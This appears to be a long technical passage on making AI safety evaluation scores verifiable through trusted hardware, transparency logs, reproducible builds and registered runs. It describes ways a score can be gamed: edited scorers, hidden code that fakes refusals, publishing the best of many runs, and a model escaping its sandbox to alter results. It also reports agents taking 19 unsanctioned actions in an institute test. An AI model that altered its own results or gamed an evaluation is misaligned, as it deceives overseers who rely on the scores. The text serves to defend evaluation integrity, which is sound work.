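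The program also has to check that its copy is current. Witnesses timestamp each signature, and Valsorda's log issues a new checkpoint at least once a day even when nothing has changed. A log of approved images could follow the same schedule, and the checking program could reject any checkpoint more than two days old. If the program can't reach the log, it should report the image's status as unknown, because accepting the image would let an attacker hide a withdrawal by blocking the connection.

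What happens to scores that already relied on the image depends on the fault, so the withdrawal entry should state the reason:

- If the scorer counts timeouts wrongly, anyone with the recorded outcomes can correct the score without running the model again.
- If the model could have escaped from the sandbox and altered its own results, the records aren't reliable, and the developer has to repeat the evaluation.
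- If a thief has stolen the auditor's signing key, approvals that the log recorded before the theft can stand, and the auditor must confirm or withdraw the later ones.
- If an entry has merely expired, scores from runs within its dates are unaffected.

### Who should run the list

Auditors are well placed to write the log entries because they know the code best. But an auditor who also ran the log could hide its own mistakes, and one whom the developer pays has a reason to be lenient. SLSA warns that a verification summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised, for instance by a malicious insider. AWS describes a service that accepts a new measurement only after a set number of authorized signers have approved it. An important evaluation could require signatures from two auditors at different firms.

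A government institute doesn't compete with the developers and can see secret test material, but it may have other conflicts of interest. The UK AI Security Institute helps develop Inspect, so if it approved harnesses based on Inspect, it would partly be judging its own work. Developers and regulators in other countries might also be reluctant to depend on it.

A standards body is better suited to defining the entry format and the minimum scope of a review than to approving releases, because it usually takes months to reach consensus and an urgent patch needs a decision within days.

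Dividing the work would be safest. Auditors would sign the entries, a neutral organization would host the log, and witnesses in several countries would sign its checkpoints. Each regulator would publish the names of the auditors whose approvals it accepts. A dishonest auditor could still approve a bad harness, but it couldn't remove the approval from the log later.

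## How often outsiders can trace a measurement to source

A list of approved images works only if rebuilders can reproduce the values on it. In September 2026, Wilde and colleagues reported that they had traced the hardware measurement back to source code for ten of 115 deployments of programs that run in TEEs. For three of those ten, they needed the developers' help.

### From 115 deployments to ten

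The researchers started with 232 projects from the community GitHub list *Awesome SGX Open Source* and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept active projects that ran in a TEE or supplied part of what runs there. A project counted as active if it had a code change after January 2020 and its owners had neither archived it by the end of 2025 nor marked it as unfit for production. Marketplace products also had to be available to buy without talking to the vendor. This left 95 projects from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one in both. The researchers counted a program once for each kind of TEE it supports, because its build may be reproducible on one and not on another.

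To test a deployment, the researchers needed source code with build instructions and a reference measurement to compare their result with. The reference could be either published or calculated from a released program. Of the 115 deployments, only 27 had both source code and a reference, 59 had source code but no reference, 7 had a reference but no source code, and 22 had neither.

The researchers then built the latest release of each of the 27, extracted the measurement with the platform's own tools, and compared it with the reference. When a build failed or the values differed, they wrote to the developers.

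| Stage | Deployments | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and a reference available | 27 | 23.5% |
| Compiled without help | 25 | 21.7% |
| Measurement matched using public documentation alone | 7 | 6.1% |
| Measurement matched, including with developers' help | 10 | 8.7% |

The figure of seven, for deployments the researchers reproduced without help, is more useful for judging an AI developer's published score, because a suspicious outsider can't count on the developer to cooperate. Even willing developers may be hard to reach. The researchers asked about all 20 deployments they couldn't reproduce alone and heard back about nine.

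The overall rate may be too harsh on the 59 deployments with source code but no reference value. Wilde and colleagues counted them all as unreproducible for that reason, but some may well build identically every time. If such a program runs as a public service that provides attestation reports, an outsider could build the source and compare the result with the measurement in a live report. Wilde and colleagues didn't try this. Outsiders currently can't look up what the measurement should be, whereas researchers in the ordinary Docker studies had two images to compare.

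A match in this study links source code to a released program, which isn't always the program a company runs on its servers. Checking which program the servers run would also require an attestation report from the live service.

### What the missing details were

In all three cases where developers' help led to a match, the obstacle was incomplete documentation. One was the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source software for running applications across several organizations that don't fully trust each other. Version 5.0.6, for Intel SGX, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The developers then said that their build server compiles the code in a folder named `/_w/CCF`, and using the same name produced a match. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing that name, and without it could not have told the mismatch from one caused by Microsoft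 adding a backdoor.

Gramine runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX. Its documentation listed Ubuntu 22.04 as a supported platform, but a build there did not match the official release, which the developers had made on Debian 11 with particular package versions, compiler flags and environment variables. Once the researchers had all of these, they reproduced the official measurement. The build configuration for MarbleRun, the third project, was not disclosed.

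The developers of Ternoa's blockchain software also replied, but they couldn't solve the problem. The researchers had fixed several broken dependencies by hand to get the code to compile, and the result still differed from the release. The developers said that some of the original dependencies are no longer known. A record made at build time, such as signed provenance with a complete list of dependencies, might have made the build reproducible.

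Traceability can vary widely within one project, such as Secret Network. Outsiders can't reproduce its SGX program because the signing key is undisclosed. Its newer software for confidential virtual machines includes instructions for building and checking it, and the researchers got a match on AMD SEV-SNP by following them. On Intel TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four runtime registers matched, but the other three registers didn't. The researchers considered whether the measuring tool was at fault, since they had needed to modify its command, but thought this unlikely because they had used the same command on the released files and their own. The developers didn't reply. A verifier would have to treat the TDX result as a failure, although it narrows the search for the cause to components that start after the firmware.

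CCF changed in a similar way. From version 6 it supports only SEV-SNP, and the researchers could reproduce the build unaided using the section on reproducible builds in its documentation. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger service still uses the older SGX version.

### Build tools and types of hardware

None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, and only one of them supplied a reference. Since most academic prototypes never have outside users who would check them, the researchers left these out when they compared build systems:

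| Main build system | Deployments | Reproducible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the first row has only seven deployments, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 10% to 82%. The last row's rate is probably low because companies that keep their source code secret usually don't reveal how they build it either. Their products would land in this row and count as unreproducible whatever tools the companies used. Teams that choose Nix may also already care more about reproducibility. The table agrees with the other evidence in favour of these tools, but it doesn't show that switching to them would raise a team's chances eightfold.

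The sample is also mostly SGX deployments (95 of 115), mainly because the GitHub list consists of SGX projects. Recent AI evaluations instead run in confidential virtual machines. Only 18 of the deployments use SEV-SNP or TDX, which support such machines, so the study's 8.7% is not an estimate for AI evaluations.

The difference could raise or lower the rate. One developer the researchers interviewed thought the amount of software in a virtual machine made reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". Yet among the non-academic deployments, 4 of 14 on SEV-SNP were reproducible, compared with 6 of 65 on SGX and none of 3 on TDX. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.099), but the four SEV-SNP successes show that reproducibility is possible for at least some virtual machines.

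### What twelve developers said

To find out why so few projects manage it, Wilde and colleagues sent 62 invitations to people who work on SGX projects and interviewed the 12 who agreed, 11 by call and one in writing.

Many participants didn't share the researchers' idea of reproducibility. Only three described it as getting the same program from the same source code. Seven spoke of repeating published results, and five of software that works as expected. After the researchers explained their meaning, only one participant called it a priority in their own project. That developer's team won't release a version that fails to reproduce. Eight said it had little or no priority. One of them said companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this".

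Making a build reproducible doesn't seem to take a prohibitive amount of work. One team that hadn't planned for reproducibility later assigned an employee to it full time for about five to six weeks. The employee removed the build's dependence on folder names, set up an automatic job to test it, and wrote a script that users could run to repeat the build. The developer who treats reproducibility as a release requirement estimated that it took 5–10% of development effort over the years, with some whole months spent on nothing else. A leading AI company could easily spare the staff for either. However, an evaluation image with GPU libraries and a large inference engine could take longer than these SGX programs did.

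Half of the participants complained of limited control over the build environment. In a large organization, the build servers often belong to another team, so a developer who wants to fix a path or a timestamp has to persuade that team first. Dependencies come from outside and change without warning. Two participants added that it's hard to find the cause when a measurement doesn't match.

Demand is weak too. The developer with the reproducible product said customers like the feature until they learn what it takes to verify it, and then settle for a checkbox. Another participant expected few people would ever rebuild anything and most would want a service or a published value they could trust, which is roughly the role of the independent rebuilders for approved images. A third thought companies would act only after a serious security failure.

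These interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are. People who accept an invitation to talk about reproducibility may care about it more than those who ignore one, so the neglect could be worse than it appears. On the other hand, half of the participants held academic positions, where prototypes are normal and nobody pays for verification. Wilde and colleagues recommend that buyers include reproducibility in their purchasing requirements. Regulators who rely on AI evaluations could also require it, and would be harder to ignore than buyers.

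### Four AI evaluations in protected hardware

AI evaluations in TEEs are newer, and their organizers have mostly used the protected hardware to keep a model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the model's owner. An evaluation can do this without giving the public anything to check.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial run with harmless material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret tests. The trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, in an SEV-SNP machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. OpenMined's open-source program PySyft managed the exchange.

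A researcher first wrote the evaluation code against made-up versions of the model and data. Both organizations then read and signed the code. They could also use Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services to check whether each layer of the machine's software matched the values they expected, though the account doesn't give the source of those values. The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the model and return the result. Only the researcher who started the run received the result.

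Two years later, Google DeepMind used PySyft with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash-Lite model in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own questions.

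*Double Blind Evals*, a joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), calls for deterministic builds from public source for every layer of software above the chip's firmware, so that any third party can rebuild it and get the same measurement. It also recommends that each participant check the attestation report without relying on a central service.

They propose partial redaction for code that has to stay secret. A party may black out sections of its code if a program called syft-restrict confirms that those sections use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. An evaluator could then approve inference code it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't leak the evaluator's questions. The score is less well protected, because hidden code could in principle detect a dangerous request and, without using a network, return a refusal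 that the ordinary model wouldn't give.

The pilot didn't meet this standard, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's inference code depends on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. The operating system came from Google's Confidential Space. Its source code is open, Google publishes reference values for it, and an outside party has validated the build pipeline. But outsiders can't reproduce the builds because each one takes private signing keys as inputs. Secret Network's SGX program has much the same problem. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

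Google therefore developed the model under test, ran the cloud, supplied the expected values for the operating system and checked the evidence. An evaluator with good reason to think that Google wouldn't tamper with its own cloud to read the questions may accept this arrangement. A reader who wants proof that Google didn't influence the result would need at least the expected values and the checking to come from someone else.

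The hardware also had no part in AVERI's grading. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff evaluated them, so an attestation report could cover how the machine produced the answers but not how AVERI scored them. This removes the risk, shown in the 200-task example, of a developer editing the scorer, because the developer never had it. But the public would have to trust any grades AVERI published. AVERI published its own pilot report, by Carly Tryens, on the day of Google's announcement. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarizes that report, AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment and nobody released a safety score. AVERI's director said it took no payment for the work, though it does accept free model access from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

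The start-up Tinfoil worked with Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, on tests of a model's internals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. The evaluators used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's internal activations while the model runs.

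Hardware protection made these runs 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. The tool forces the inference engine to send the graphics processor hundreds of separate instructions for each token instead of replaying a recorded sequence, and much of the slowdown from the protection arises in that traffic. A large model's size no longer prevents it from running in a TEE. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that such a setup gives both parties "cryptographic proof of exactly what ran". Their article contains timings but no safety score, and it gives the public no measurement to look up.

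The Cambridge prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, from June 2025, is the only one of the four designed to give the public a large part in checking. Under the protocol, the materials for rebuilding its test environment would go into a transparency log, together with the attestations. The main experiments measured speed, cost and accuracy, but didn't test whether a second party would get the same image. None of the academic projects in the 115-deployment study was reproducible, so it would be unwise to assume that this one is. Its scores are easier to check, since the model and the benchmarks are available to anyone. An outsider can run the tests again and see whether the results are similar, though they won't be identical because the model's output is partly random.

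### What outsiders received

The next table covers only disclosure to the public, as described in the organizers' accounts. "Not stated" means the account doesn't cover the point, so the material may still exist.

| Evaluation | Code | Image digests | Reference values | Build instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute (2024) | PySyft is open source; evaluation code not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
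| Cambridge prototype (June 2025) | Base image public by design; test code goes only to regulators | Public by design; values not stated | Not stated | Build scripts public by design |
| Tinfoil and Pour Demain (June 2026) | vllm-lens is open source; the rest not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind and partners (August 2026) | PySyft and the operating system are open source; part of the inference code is closed even to AVERI | Not stated | Published for the operating system; not stated for the rest | Operating system can't be reproduced; not stated for the rest |

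Wilde and colleagues' test requires source code with build instructions and a reference. The 2024 pilot and the Tinfoil work would fail it before anyone tried to compile them. The Cambridge prototype would qualify if its materials are available as the design intends. Google DeepMind's pilot has a reference for one layer, but that layer is known not to be reproducible. None of the accounts mentions an outsider who rebuilt the software and got the same measurement.

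The people who took part could check considerably more:

| Evaluation | Checks open to the participants | Checks open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute | Read and sign all the evaluation code; query the attestation services; review a shared log of actions | Not stated |
| Cambridge prototype | Auditor and regulator agree on the test code and data; auditor and model owner check the enclave before sending anything | By design, rebuild the base image and compare the logged digests, without reading secret test code |
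| Tinfoil and Pour Demain | Agree on the computation and receive proof of what ran | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind and partners | Request a signed hash of the software; review the readable code; approve or refuse each run | Read the open-source parts and look up the operating system's reference values |

These checks can be very useful to the participants. In the 2024 pilot, each organization read every line of the evaluation code before it ran, and so learned more than an outsider with a perfect rebuild would learn about a secret scorer. AVERI could have refused to send its questions if something had looked wrong. The checks protect participants because they can decline to take part, which someone who reads about the test afterwards can't do.

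The public checks on Google DeepMind's pilot are weaker than they may appear in the table. Readers can look up the operating system's reference values, but these are useful only with the attestation report from the run, and the technical report doesn't mention anyone releasing it. The technical report also gives the PySyft version as "v0.10.x", which covers a series of releases, so a reader wouldn't know which one to build. Apple discloses more about each release of the servers that process its customers' private requests.

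Little of the missing material is secret. The partners could publish the attestation report, the exact PySyft release, the digest of its container, the expected measurements and salted commitments to the test questions without exposing any weights or questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that AI companies treat even the size of a model's weights or serving code as sensitive, but a digest doesn't reveal size. The proprietary inference code is harder to trace because outsiders can't rebuild it. Google would need an attested build or an auditor with permission to read the code, and in this pilot even AVERI couldn't inspect all of it.

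## What a matching measurement leaves unproved

Suppose the 200-task evaluation passes all six checks, no unmeasured setting reached the machine, and no malicious package came in with valid provenance. An outsider then knows which code produced the 74%, but the score could still mislead. The auditor may have overlooked a fault in the code, or a corrupted compiler may have added one. The developer may have run the harness many times and published the best result. The 200 requests may also be a poor measure of danger.

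### Faults that reviewers miss

NEAR AI sells access to AI models that run in TEEs, and it publishes its code so that outsiders can compare it with the hardware's reports. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that in November 2026 an attacker used a vulnerability in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, to run code on one server. The attacker could then have read the requests on that server, including confidential ones. The company adds that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software running inside the TEE.

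Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that teemoon, an outside company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. Its reviewers noted in August that the engine's administrator control routes required no password, and in September that only a separate proxy program kept outside requests away from those routes. The attacker used two other faults that the reviewers had missed, one in the engine and one in the proxy.

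Miller describes a similar failure at Venice, a service that resells private inference. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had covered the code that contained a flaw in Venice's encryption, and none had found it. Four independent reviews that each had a 50% chance of finding the flaw would all miss it only one time in 16. More likely, each review's chance was much lower or the reviewers shared a blind spot.

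These cases aren't a fair sample, because people write about reviews that failed. Most of the reviewers were unpaid. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which covered a component that several providers share. He knows of no bug bounty that covers the providers. A paid team might do better. The one that examined WhatsApp's system found 28 issues, though nobody knows how many it missed.

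The warning about the control routes was public for at least two months, which is the most useful detail for an auditor of evaluation code. teemoon could publish the warning but couldn't stop NEAR AI from running the image. An auditor who signs approvals has more power, and should refuse to sign while such a weakness remains unfixed, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. An evaluation is also easier to close off than a public service, because a harness that runs its own model can work through its tasks without incoming connections, while NEAR AI's servers have to accept customer requests.

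Scoring faults need a different kind of search, because they usually aren't security flaws. The auditor can run the scorer on transcripts with known outcomes, as in the test of the secret scorer. Someone else can also plant ten scoring errors in a copy of the harness before the auditor reads it, to estimate how thorough the review is. If the auditor finds seven, they have perhaps missed three in ten similar errors in the real code.

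### Compilers that add hidden code

Even a perfect review covers only what people wrote. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used his lecture for the 1983 Turing Award to show how a compiler could insert malicious code that appears in no source file. Two earlier researchers had briefly explored the idea, according to Drexel and colleagues, but Thompson made it widely known. The attack is called "trusting trust", and against the 200-task harness it could work like this:

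1. The attacker edits the source code of a C compiler. Whenever the compiler recognizes the source of the Python interpreter, it adds instructions that make the interpreter treat timeouts in `scorer.py` as refusals.
2. The attacker makes a second edit. Whenever the compiler recognizes its own source code, it adds both edits to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version, then deletes both edits from the source.
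4. Anyone who now uses the compiled program to build the compiler from its clean source gets another corrupted compiler.

The source code of the scorer, the interpreter and the compiler is now clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the corruption. Rebuilding with the corrupted compiler doesn't reveal it either, because everyone who does so gets the same bad interpreter. Imamura notes that a malicious toolchain would also defeat an attested build, even if the measurement were correct.

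Diverse double-compiling can expose the attack. It needs a second compiler from an independent source:

```
A  =  the compiler program under test
s  =  the source code of A
T  =  the second compiler

X  =  the result of compiling s with T
Y  =  the result of compiling s with X

A passes if Y and A are identical
```

X and A contain different bytes because T translates source code differently from A. But if A has no hidden edits, both programs do what s describes, so they should produce identical output when they compile s. If A does have hidden edits, Y will lack them and the comparison will fail. The method requires a deterministic compiler that was used to compile itself, and it assumes that T doesn't contain the same hidden edits. A match shows that A corresponds to s, but somebody still has to read s.

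Bootstrappable builds start from a program small enough to inspect by hand, rather than from a ready-made compiler. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Since 2022 the Linux distribution GNU Guix has been able to start from a binary of 357 bytes. The chain can be long, because a simple compiler often can't build the latest version of a complex one. For example, one small C compiler can build the widely used compiler GCC only up to version 4.7, which can then build newer versions.

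Some build dependencies are still circular. The build tool Gradle, for example, depends on the programming language Kotlin, whose own build depends on Gradle. A bootstrapped C compiler could build a harness's Python interpreter and Linux kernel, but not NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. The corrected Dockerfile installs prebuilt Debian packages, so someone would have to rebuild those with the bootstrapped compiler. A developer who wants a higher score has much easier methods than corrupting a compiler, so an auditor with limited time should examine the scorer first.

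### Why identical images give different scores

The same harness can give 74% on Monday and 76% on Tuesday without any tampering. One cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the inference engine picks one at random. Starting the random number generator from a fixed value, called a seed, makes the engine repeat its picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't control the other cause, rounding in the processor's arithmetic.

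Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel. Its software sets the order based on the type of GPU and the number of requests in the current batch, and a different order can produce a tiny rounding difference. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

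In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on four benchmarks and three types of NVIDIA GPU, with sampling turned off. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31–100% of the problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. On a single type of GPU, repeated runs differed in up to 25% of comparisons. Scores vary less than text, because differently worded answers can both be right. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings.

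The prompt template for Llama 3.2 also caused variation unrelated to arithmetic. It inserts the current date, so the model received different prompts on different days. This alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of problems. An approved harness should therefore set a fixed date.

Making the arithmetic repeatable slows inference. The direct method is to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs this way in 2025, but processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. The SGLang team later cut the loss to about 34%. The loss depends heavily on the model and workload. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in *CoRun* (2026).

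Their own system keeps the faster routines and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text, so the order of additions stays the same. It processed 15–324% more text than the direct method. Padding wastes computation when only a few requests are active, but an evaluation can usually run many tasks at once. In *LLM-42* (2026), the engine instead generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of additions, and redoes any part that differs. This adds little work if only a few requests need repeatable answers, but in an evaluation they all do.

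Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software. Cooper and colleagues built a system that also works across GPU types, by restricting the main calculations to operations that every GPU rounds the same way. The text matched on all three GPU types in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem produced different text but the same final answer. The system was 1.17–3.1 times as fast as an earlier one with the same aim. But they tested it on single GPUs with models of up to eight billion parameters, so its overhead for a leading model is unknown.

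With repeatable inference, an auditor who has access to the model could rerun ten of the 200 tasks and expect an exact match. The score would be no more accurate, because a fixed seed only repeats one set of random picks. Evaluators should use several seeds and publish the average and the spread. Even with repeatable inference, a busy machine can push a run past its time limit. A token limit, which Inspect supports, would avoid that problem.

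### Publishing the best of many runs

A developer can exploit this variation. Suppose the model always refuses 128 of the 200 requests, never refuses 32, and refuses each of the other 40 half the time. On average it refuses 148, or 74%. If a regulator requires 77%, the developer needs 154 refusals in one run:

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one reaches 77% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 19% |
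| 20 | 56% |
| 100 | 98% |

The regulator's random number doesn't stop the developer from starting the approved harness 20 times with the same number and getting a valid report for each run. Imamura points out the same weakness in certificates for audits of secret code.

Medical researchers have a similar problem and register clinical trials before starting them. An AI developer could do the same by adding an entry to a public transparency log before the evaluation. The entry would give the digests of the model, harness and settings, the number of runs, the method for combining their scores, and a deadline for publishing the scores. The regulator would then issue a random number for each registered run, and the harness would derive its seed from that number. Otherwise, a developer with repeatable inference could try many seeds in private and register the best one.

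Registration alone wouldn't reveal extra runs with the same number, so the harness should also log every launch. Before the first task, it would send an entry to the log and wait for proof that the entry had been added. The developer couldn't remove this step without changing the measurement, and blocking the network would stop the evaluation from starting. If the log showed 20 launches and the developer published one result, anyone could see that 19 results were missing.

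Some unfinished runs might be accidental crashes. To help distinguish these from runs the developer stopped deliberately, the harness could log its progress, but not the scores, after every 20 tasks. A run that stopped after 180 tasks would deserve more suspicion than one that failed at the start. The harness should also keep all results encrypted until the end, so that the developer can't watch a run and stop it when the score looks bad.

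Neither remedy covers practice runs outside the TEE. The harness code is public, so a developer who knows the requests can test 50 versions of the model on an ordinary machine and register the best one. The log would contain only one, properly registered run. The best protection is to keep the requests secret from the developer, which is another reason for the auditor to send them directly to the TEE.

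### The wrong machine or a broken one

An auditor who sends secret requests to a TEE must also know that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one in the attestation report. Many systems check this with attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted connections. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished internet draft, analyses seven ways to tie the report to the connection during its opening exchange. All seven allowed an attacker to pass on a genuine report from a different machine, assuming the attacker could obtain a key that software inside the genuine machine generated. The draft recommends attesting after the opening exchange. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy, which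 ties the report to the connection's temporary key and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. People who only read a published score are less exposed, because the signature covers the results file no matter who delivers it.

The hardware can also fail. According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker with the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect connections to a compromised machine. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail can extract such keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that these attacks rely on how current processors encrypt memory, and considers waiting for new hardware to fix this unrealistic. It proposes that the organization guarding a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. A verifier compares this identifier with the one in the hardware's evidence, which takes about five milliseconds. This would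 help if a neutral cloud provider guarded the machine, but not if the developer did.

### Whether the test measures danger

If the machine is genuine, the code is correct and the run was chosen honestly, the result shows that the model explicitly refused 148 of these 200 requests, but not how dangerous the model is. Imamura leaves the equivalent question about code audits to the people who rely on them, and takes the quality of the audit tools as given.

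Tests that look alike can measure different things. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) compares several tests of refusal. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, so a high refusal rate is a bad result. In Blind Refusal, every user wants to break a rule, but some of the rules are unjust or obsolete, so the right response depends on the rule. In the 200-task example, a high refusal rate is supposed to be good. The same model could refuse often in all three tests, and its developer could publish whichever result looked best.

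The test setup also limits what a result means. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model providers' filters against cyberattacks. That is a sensible way to study what the agents might do without the filters, but it doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour with the filters on. A developer who tests a model with its filters on and then releases the weights could misjudge how the model will behave, because anyone could run it without the filters.

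The 74% has similar limits. The scorer counts the 12 harmful answers the same way whether their instructions are dangerous or useless. If the test contains only direct requests, a model with a perfect score might still explain a dangerous procedure to someone who asks about one harmless-looking step at a time.

Evaluators can gather evidence on these questions that a digest can't provide. Specialists in the relevant danger can judge whether the requests are realistic and whether the harmful answers would actually help someone. Evaluators can also run the approved harness on a version of the model that its developer has trained to comply with dangerous requests. If that version also scores about 74%, the test can't distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. A much lower score would be encouraging, but it would show only that the test detects large differences. The auditor's entry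 for the approved image should state what the test covers, for example "direct written requests, with the developer's filters on", so that people don't mistake the score for a measure of the model's overall safety.
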